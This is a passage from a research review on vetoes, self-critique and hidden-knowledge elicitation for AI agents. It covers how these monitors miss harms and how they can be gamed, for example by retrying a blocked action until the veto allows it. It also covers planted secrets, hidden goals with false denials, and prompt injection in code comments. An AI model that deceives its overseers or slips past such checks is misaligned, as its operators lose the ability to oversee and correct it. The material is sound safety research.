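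On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of the unsafe sequences before the first hazardous action, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. It had trained on other examples from the same benchmark. On three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it detected between 74% and 77% of the unsafe sequences, and false alarms rose to between 10% and 29%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, its safety rate was 73%.

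Lin and colleagues also tested a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one. On one of the unfamiliar benchmarks, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while detection stayed about the same. This is good evidence that prediction makes the veto more accurate. But because DreamGuard's predictor is separate from the planner, it would not improve as the planner does.

JANUS, another system from 2026, is trained to predict risks and reach a verdict together. According to Zhao and colleagues, the training rewards predictions that help the system reach the right safety judgement. That should keep the predictions relevant, but a prediction can help with the verdict without accurately describing what will happen. Operators who wanted to apply their own definition of harm to the predictions might find that the details they need are missing.

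### Advice and veto compared

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's own predictions make it a safer agent. Normally, the same model chose the actions and predicted their consequences. The researchers compared a *veto*, in which a gate could send an action back for revision, with optional *advice* and with *no prediction*.

One set of tasks was digital office work with rules about permissions and private information. The table gives each model's scores, from 0 to 100, first for following the safety rules and then for completing the task.

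| Model | No prediction | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The veto improved the safety score of every model, by 6.7 points on average. Advice made almost no difference on average. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three baselines without predictions. But the gains from the veto for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash are much larger than that 2-point range.

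The veto raised the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra also completed noticeably less of their work with the veto.

The other set consisted of simulated household tasks, such as pouring water near electrical equipment. The veto raised the share of these tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for GLM-5.3-Flash from 28% to 21%. The share changed by less than two percentage points for the other two models. These figures are also noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra completed 5.5 percentage points fewer household tasks safely when advice was available, even though it never asked for any.

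Advice didn't help, in part because the agents asked for a forecast in only 25% to 47% of the office tasks. When they received one, they usually changed their next action, but this corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues cite similar results from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents rarely consulted a world model and sometimes misread its predictions. Making them run the simulation didn't consistently help either.

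Agents could also treat a forecast as permission. In one office task, an agent wrote a compliance report and then asked the predictor about the risk of filing it. The predictor checked for private data, found none, and reported a risk of zero. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a different rule, one that limited which records the agent could access.

The veto improved safety more when it used the planner's own predictions than when it used another model's. With Qwen3.5-27B choosing the actions, a veto based on its own predictions raised its safety score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for one based on Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 for one based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If shared errors were the main problem, a different predictor should have done better.

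This result is encouraging for the proposal and shows no sign of self-attribution bias, models' tendency to judge their own actions leniently. However, the other predictors may simply have been worse at these tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the planner and predictor missed the same harm, and their agents did not search through many plans, which is when shared errors would do the most damage.

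### Forecasts of later harm

A predictor can have high accuracy and still miss most of the rare harms that a veto needs to catch. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and the predictor flags only one of them, with no false alarms, it is right 96% of the time, but its recall, the share of risky actions that it detects, is 20%.

Zhao and colleagues measured recall by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded task and asking about risks up to six actions ahead. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but several models had much lower recall beyond the first action. Asking a model to predict the steps one by one did not reliably help. With the full safety rules for the task, the models could detect more of the risks and were more likely to identify the right violation, so they had missed some risks because they lacked information about what counted as harm.

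The test may be harder than the task a real veto would face. To predict a risk four actions ahead, a model had to predict the agent's next actions and their consequences, and it was given only the agent's past actions, not its intended ones. A planner usually has at least a rough plan, so a veto that received the plan along with the world model would have less to predict. SafePred already gives its predictor the agent's current plan. Removing the guidance that keeps this plan up to date lowered SafePred's compliance on long-term risks to 93.2%, the same as with no guardrail.

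Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built specifically to simulate the environments agents work in, also had more stable recall than most models when it judged later risks directly. The weakness at longer horizons may therefore shrink as models improve, and the tests don't include the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Altered forecasts and a real sandbox

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to find out whether their content mattered. In one test, they replaced each verdict's explanation with an irrelevant remark about the files in the workspace. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

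They conclude that safety gains need not come from a faithful use of the prediction. That is true of the explanation, but the gate still had the original verdict and blocked the same kinds of action. The result mainly suggests that a veto can work even if the agent learns nothing from it. The explanation seems to help the agent find an acceptable alternative, which is why completion fell without it. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, removing or damaging the explanation lowered both safety and completion scores.

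Reversing the verdicts, so that the gate blocked actions the predictor classified as safe and allowed those it classified as dangerous, had a larger effect. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of any test with that model, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed veto blocks most of the work, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks very few rules. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have preferred the reversed veto to the real one.

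In the last test, the researchers replaced the forecast with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where they could carry out the proposed action and check the result. This gave the veto an essentially perfect prediction of the immediate outcome, as far as the safety checks could detect it. The sandbox made little difference to GLM-5.3-Flash or to Qwen3.5-27B, whose safety score was 84.7 with the sandbox and 85.1 with forecasts. Gemini-3.7-Flash improved from 72.2 to 82.4 and also completed slightly more of its work.

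Better short-term predictions would therefore help some models considerably. The other models' remaining violations must have different causes, such as rules that the checks don't cover or harms that appear only after several steps. For example, the clinic could test the switch-off command on a copy of its control system and learn that the backup freezer turns off as expected, but not what happens to the vaccines when the main freezer fails three weeks later.

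The veto can also allow an action it has already blocked, as happened in one household task. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The veto blocked this and returned an instruction to switch off the strip first, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent proposed pouring again while the strip was still live. The predictor's explanation was that pouring was essential to the task and manageable with care. It rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and the benchmark recorded a safety failure.

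In effect, the agent had searched for an error in the veto by trying again. The situation had become no safer, but each new request can produce a different answer from a predictor. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the earlier verdict until something relevant changes, or by limiting the number of attempts.

### Planners with no reason to mislead

None of these experiments tested a planner that gains from misleading the veto. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that SafePred's agents are not malicious. The robots' filters calculate their predictions directly from a simulator or world model, so the planner cannot misreport them. The language models state their predictions in words, but the researchers did not train them to get their own actions approved.

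The experiments can therefore show whether a model predicts a harm and whether a veto uses that prediction well. Even with planners that had no incentive to lie, the vetoes missed a substantial share of the harm. A dishonest planner would add to these failures, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

The experiments also leave open whether honest forecasts would stay honest if developers rewarded an agent for completing tasks while a veto checked its actions against the agent's own world model. Researchers could test this in the sandbox by comparing the model's forecasts with real outcomes before and after such training, and by having the model judge identical actions proposed by another agent. If it began to underestimate the risk only for its own proposals, the training would probably be the cause.

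## Experiments in which a language model judges its own actions

In self-critique, the planner's own language model judges the proposed action. This is the simplest way to give a veto the planner's foresight, because it doesn't require isolating a world model or training a reporter. The critic and the planner are the same network, so they have the same knowledge. For example, if the clinic's agent has learned that warmth spoils vaccines, its critic has learned this too.

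Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. A model may therefore benefit from checking its own work even when it has learned nothing new, much as a person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute after taking an hour to fill it in.

A new question can also draw on knowledge that the model didn't use the first time. For example, an agent that has to save energy looks for things to switch off, such as a backup freezer. Asking the same model what could go wrong without the freezer can lead it to consider the vaccines that depend on it. Tang and colleagues relied on this effect when they built their verifier.

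### Critique and revision

An early and influential use of self-critique was in training. *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, started with a model that was helpful but not trained to avoid harm. The researchers gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes what happened next:

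1. The researchers asked the model to identify what was harmful about its answer. It replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
2. They asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against hacking.
3. They repeated the critique and revision, up to four revisions per prompt. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
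4. They trained a new model to give the revised answers directly.

In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers used its choices to train a preference model, which then provided the reward for further training.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, so the model evidently had relevant knowledge that it hadn't used in its original answer. But the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a rewrite.

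A veto can't rely on a rewrite in this way. If the critic overstates a danger, the veto blocks a harmless action, and if the critic misses one, the harmful action goes ahead. The critic's task in these experiments was also easier, because the harm was usually visible in the answer itself and the critic didn't have to predict what would happen to a freezer three weeks later.

### Detecting a flaw and describing it

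Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked whether a model's critiques include all the flaws it can detect. They trained one model to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. Most of their experiments involved summarising one aspect of a text. In one example, the model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

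To compare how well the model detects flaws with how well it describes them, the researchers had it write two answers and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The second used its written critiques, which people rated for validity and severity. If the estimates select better answers than the critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't describe.

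The critiques selected worse answers on the summaries and on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but better answers on six-digit addition and a reading test. The gap on the summaries was about the same for small and large models, and the other tasks showed no consistent trend with model size. OpenAI concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

Part of the gap may have a less interesting explanation. Saunders and colleagues mention that a model might recognise a writing style that often goes with flawed summaries without noticing any particular flaw.

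A veto can block an action when the model detects harm, even if the model doesn't describe that harm. Saunders and colleagues calculated the model's estimate as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". If a model gives "Yes, this is harmful" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.54, the score is 0.1. The written answer would probably be "No", but a veto with a threshold of 0.05 would still block the action. However, the score isn't necessarily an accurate probability of harm, and operators can't learn from it what the danger is. It also doesn't help the agent find a safer alternative, and such help was useful in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

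Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. This was encouraging for self-critique, but later experiments have found that models can be lenient towards their own actions and that a critic often misses the same things as the planner.

### Leniency towards the model's own actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that it is their own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and three formats:

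- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The clearest results came from software patches, because the researchers could run tests to see which patches worked. The models tried to fix real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and rated their own patches for correctness.

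The researchers measured the quality of the ratings by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Perfect ratings have an AUROC of 1, and random ratings 0.5.

| Format | AUROC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
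| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, developers could have compensated by changing the threshold. Because the rise was unequal, any threshold would let through more incorrect patches or block more correct ones.

The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one experiment, the researchers hid instructions in code comments, an attack called prompt injection. They kept only the cases where the model followed the instructions and wrote an insecure patch. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

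In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. A veto with almost any threshold would block the disclosure in the first format and allow it in the second. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. The patch's position in the conversation did matter, and usually so did whether the model had really produced it. When a model rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn formats.

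A developer could therefore test a self-critique on a standard set of actions from other sources, find that it works almost perfectly, and then deploy a much weaker veto. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

They recommend copying the transcript and the proposed action into a new context and asking for the rating there. This is easy to do, but it takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work already done in the existing conversation.

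The bias appeared in every model, though not in every task. The tasks were short, so the experiments don't show how strong the bias is after hours of work, and they don't cover models released since. But they show that a veto can be too lenient toward the planner even when the model is very unlikely to be trying to deceive anyone.

### Knowledge that the model does not use

A model may approve its own mistake because it judges its own work leniently or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the mistake. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own reply.

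Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models that were not reasoning models, meaning they had not been trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed to correct their errors.

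Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some were even better at correcting errors in their own replies. Tsui attributes this partly to training data, since the examples used to train ordinary chat models contain few corrections, while those produced by reasoning models contain many. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that more reasoning doesn't cure self-attribution bias, because a model may learn to correct a calculation in progress without becoming a fair judge of its own decisions. Tsui's models could correct a planted error as they continued their reply, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a finished action.

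The planted errors also make self-critique look more promising than it is, because the model would usually have known how to avoid them. Tsui therefore also tested errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in statements of fact. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

When the errors were presented as someone else's, the models missed about nine in ten. The share they detected is a minimum for how often they had the knowledge to find the error, because a model may fail to use its knowledge on a user's message too.

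Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, got similarly modest results with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review in a new session found 27% of them, about the same as a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session did worse, finding 23% and raising more false complaints. The experiment was small and some of its records are unreliable, but the model clearly wasn't a thorough reviewer even in a new session.

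### Errors that different models share

Developers could use a different model as the critic, in the hope that it won't make the same mistakes as the planner. However, the critic would no longer be guaranteed to have all the information the planner has, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

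When one model grades another, the grader accepts any wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias towards models that resemble the grader. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured similarity as

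(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is about 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a weaker correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right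 51% of the time.

The same researchers compared 130 models and found that more capable models had more similar errors. If this trend continues, switching to another company's model will provide less and less protection. The disadvantage of sharing the planner's model would also shrink, because a separate critic would make many of the same errors.

None of these figures directly measures how often a veto misses a harm that the planner missed. In a multiple-choice test, two models can give different wrong answers, but a veto can miss a harm only by allowing the action. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) at least counts the cases in which one model is right and the other wrong. It samples several answers from each model, compares every possible pair, and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number in which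 at least one answer is wrong.

For example, suppose two models each answer a question five times. One is wrong four times and the other three times, always with the same wrong answer. Of the 25 pairs of answers, 12 share the error and 2 contain no error, so the score is 12/23, or 0.52. The measure used by Kim and colleagues would be 100%, because it leaves out the 11 pairs in which one model could have corrected the other.

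### Votes and vetoes

Polling many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A majority vote wastes most of that knowledge. A veto could use more of it by blocking an action whenever any model objects, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each of the 15 models wrongly objected to 2% of harmless actions, and their false alarms were independent, the veto would block 26% of harmless actions. That figure would be lower if the models tended to make the same errors, but the extra models would then also catch fewer harms.

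In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) directly compared self-checking with checking by other models. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together. If a model is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

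Models gained least from checking their own answers and generally most from a checker in a different model family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' work but reduced the gain from checking their own. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

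The checkers received each problem and proposed answer without the conversation that had produced the answer. The poor results of self-checking therefore can't be entirely due to models being more lenient when they judge an answer within the conversation that produced it.

Checks were most useful for logic puzzles and mathematics, where a proposed answer is often easier to verify than to find, and less useful when verifying an answer required the same factual knowledge as producing it. The clinic's veto involves both kinds of problem. A critic may work out that the backup is the vaccines' only protection if the main freezer fails, even though the planner overlooked this. But if the model has the wrong failure rate for the main freezer, asking again is unlikely to produce the right one.

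These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose veto worked better with the agent's own model than with either of two others. But Zhao and colleagues tested only one acting model, and the advantage of using a different model for the veto depends on how much that model knows about the task as well as on how much its errors differ from the acting model's. Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence about errors, but it comes from questions with definite answers rather than actions with consequences. Developers would have to test the veto with both their planner's own model and a different one.

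### The harms that reach the veto

A veto's overall detection rate can be very misleading when it shares the planner's errors. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 harmful plans. It predicts the harm in 920 of them and drops those plans, but misses the harm in the other 80 and proposes them. Now compare two vetoes, each of which would miss 10% of the 1,000 harms:

| Harmful plans | Number | Missed by a veto with shared errors | Missed by a veto with independent errors |
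|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped by the planner | 920 | 28 | 92 |
| Proposed by the planner | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

In a test on all 1,000 plans, both vetoes would have a detection rate of 90%. In use, only the 80 proposed plans reach them. The veto with independent errors blocks 72 of these, and the veto with shared errors blocks 8, or 10%. This is close to the highest rate at which Tsui's models caught their own natural errors when those errors appeared to be someone else's.

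The calculation assumes that the planner avoids the harms it predicts. If it optimized only for saving energy, it might propose all 1,000 plans, and the veto with shared errors would block 900 of them. Self-critique is therefore most useful against harms the planner predicts but does not avoid, and least useful against harms it fails to predict.

Developers should measure a veto's detection rate on harmful plans that the planner itself has proposed. Testing on harmful plans written by people or other models would hide the errors that the veto shares with the planner, and might also hide any self-attribution bias.

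### What a fresh context can repair

A model can judge an action too leniently because the action appears to be its own. Asking it to judge the action in a new conversation can prevent this. If the clinic's agent rates switching off the backup as safe in the original conversation, the same model may recognise the danger in a new one. The new conversation must include the relevant facts, such as where the vaccines are, or the critic will have less information than the planner.

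But a fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model underestimates the main freezer's failure rate, a hundred copies of it could all judge the switch-off safe, and their agreement would be almost no evidence that it is. The critic needs new information, such as the freezer's service records, or the veto needs a model trained on different data.

Operators can look for leniency by comparing the model's ratings of the same action in the original conversation and in a fresh one. If the risk rating is much higher in the fresh conversation, the model had relevant knowledge that it wasn't applying to its own action. A low rating in both could mean that the action is safe, that the model doesn't know about the danger, or that it represents the danger internally without reporting it.

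## Experiments on getting models to reveal what they know

Researchers can tell whether a model is hiding a danger or is unaware of it only if they already know what the model knows. They usually arrange this by training a fact into a model and training the model to deny it. They can then count how often a given method recovers the fact.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models separately on twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he accepts 14 + 23 = 47 and rejects 37.

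The researchers then used probes to look for the correct answer inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. These probes multiplied each number by a weight and added the results to get a score.

A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's own answer, because the two nearly always match on those questions. Testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which one it learned. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, so it mostly tracked the correct answer even when the model gave a false one.

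In a harder test, closer to what a veto needs, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have had an AUROC of 0.53, and one with full access to Alice's knowledge would have had 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher. The clinic could similarly train a probe on plans whose results staff had checked, then apply it to plans they couldn't check.

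Probes on the middle layers did best, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's false answer. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as any other on the trusted questions. Developers can follow this rule without knowing the answers to the other questions.

Probes that can be trained without correct answers would be ideal for harms that nobody can check. Two such methods each recovered 54% of the gap on the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, as developers would want to do, they recovered only 15% and 36%.

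Later work has tried to distinguish knowledge a model hides from knowledge it lacks. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for signs of recognition. Dingeto gives a model several candidate answers and uses its activations to find the one it recognises as correct. When eight models were instructed to answer wrongly, this method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, accuracy was 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell to about that level after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge.

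A veto could use such a test to check whether a low risk rating reflects ignorance. But a person or the model itself must first list "the vaccines spoil" as a candidate. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to evade the test can defeat it.

### Planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold three kinds of secret. Each model learned to use its secret and learned from adversarial examples not to disclose it.

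| Secret | How training planted it | Success of the best methods under direct questioning |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | 300 conversations in which the model gives hints about the word, which never appears | Low |
| An instruction in a simple code, Base64 | 43,000 examples in which the model follows the coded instruction without revealing it | Over 90% |
| The user's gender | 500 personal questions with answers that suit only a man or only a woman | Over 90% |

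A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret, using one method at a time. The most successful methods in all three settings used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where it has had less training in secrecy. Even these methods did poorly on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better.

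Methods that used the model's activations generally helped the auditor too, but less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Similarly, if the clinic's planner has learned to call its plans safe, it may do so without computing anything about the vaccines. A veto's probe would probably work better on activations from when the planner is predicting what its plan will do.

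Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made the activation-based methods look far better at finding the secret word than they later proved to be.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models instead of models with planted secrets. The Qwen3 models have correct knowledge of politically sensitive topics but learned in training to conceal it. Prefilling was again among the most effective methods, along with example conversations and fine-tuning for honesty, so the way Cywiński and colleagues planted their secrets does not fully explain prefilling's success.

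Prefilling would be easy to add to a harm veto. Developers could start the planner's forecast with "The most serious harm this plan could cause is" and have the planner finish the sentence. But the planner might invent a harm for a harmless plan, and experiments in which every model has a secret can't measure how often that would happen.

### Lies and learned denials

A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may produce the words without representing them internally as false, so it isn't necessarily lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models with planted secrets and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. For example, the model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. If a probe doesn't detect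 a lie in such a model, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". When asked the user's gender directly, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so.

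The researchers tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the medians ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.65. A detector that caught 5% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would score 0.52.

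The threshold was part of the problem. Two of the detectors still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time, but they missed most of the lies at the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary text. A veto would have the same problem if developers set its threshold using familiar plans.

A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

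A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results from probes in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 conversations, about half containing a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so the labels were easy to check. The researchers built probes that combine information from several layers and many words, then tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They tested whether the probes could distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from a true denial of a goal it didn't have.

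The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The median was 0.91. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was again 0.91, even though the models had learned to deny their goals. It therefore makes sense for a developer to try the simple question before building an elaborate probe.

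One model pursued its hidden goal only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. It then steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. It behaved normally with users on the free tier. With false alarms on 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when it talks to a free user.

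This complicates the advice to have a critic judge actions in a fresh context, where it is less lenient. A fresh context may omit whatever activates the hidden goal, and then there may be nothing for the critic or a probe to detect. Developers could run the check in both contexts and block the action if either indicates harm, though this would produce more false alarms.

### Monitors for harmful requests

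A monitor could try to read harm directly from a model's activations instead of looking for lies. This would be a useful check only if the activations contain an assessment of harm that doesn't depend on what the model has decided to do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with 15 open models and 38 ways of reading their activations.

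A harm score might reflect either the model's judgment of the request, based on its topic and what it asks for, or the model's plan to refuse. Both kinds of score can look accurate, because models refuse many harmful requests. But if persuasive wording gets the model to comply with a harmful request, a score based on its plan will fall too, and the monitor will miss the request.

To tell these apart, the researchers examined requests that one model refused and another answered. Suppose that 70% of the time, model A's score is higher for a request it refused than for one it answered. Model B refused the requests A answered, so if B's score reflects the same judgment, it will be higher for B's refusals only 30% of the time. The researchers added the two proportions and subtracted 1, so a shared judgment gives 0. If each model's score were higher for its own refusals 70% of the time, the result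 would be 0.4.

They applied this test to Latent Guard, an existing monitor, at two positions. The result was 0.04 at the end of the user's request, so the monitor's score there was mostly a judgment. It was 0.23 just before the model's reply, so the score there partly followed the model's own decision.

The researchers then measured detection on 2,248 misleadingly worded requests, which were either harmful but innocent-looking or harmless but alarming. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The models refused 32% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard caught 44% when it used the position just before the reply, and 23% when it used the end of the request. These figures are medians. Within a single model, the typical gain over refusal was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points.

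Every method that clearly beat refusal followed the model's own decision. Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals, by searching each reply for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. Latent Guard therefore often detected reluctance that the search had missed.

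Separate classifiers with no access to the model's activations did about as well. One that used only a numerical summary of the request's text caught 33%, and Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, caught 40%. The study tested fairly simple probes at two positions in models with up to 32 billion parameters, so larger probes like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues might do better.

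The study concerns harmful requests and doesn't test forecasts of an action's consequences. The clinic's instruction to save energy is harmless, and the danger comes from what happens if the main freezer fails. A score for that danger could still have a similar flaw. It might instead measure the planner's reluctance to switch off the backup, and would then be low for the plans the planner proposes. Developers could check for this by finding situations where two planners choose differently and testing whether each planner's harm score follows its own choice.

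### Training for honest reports

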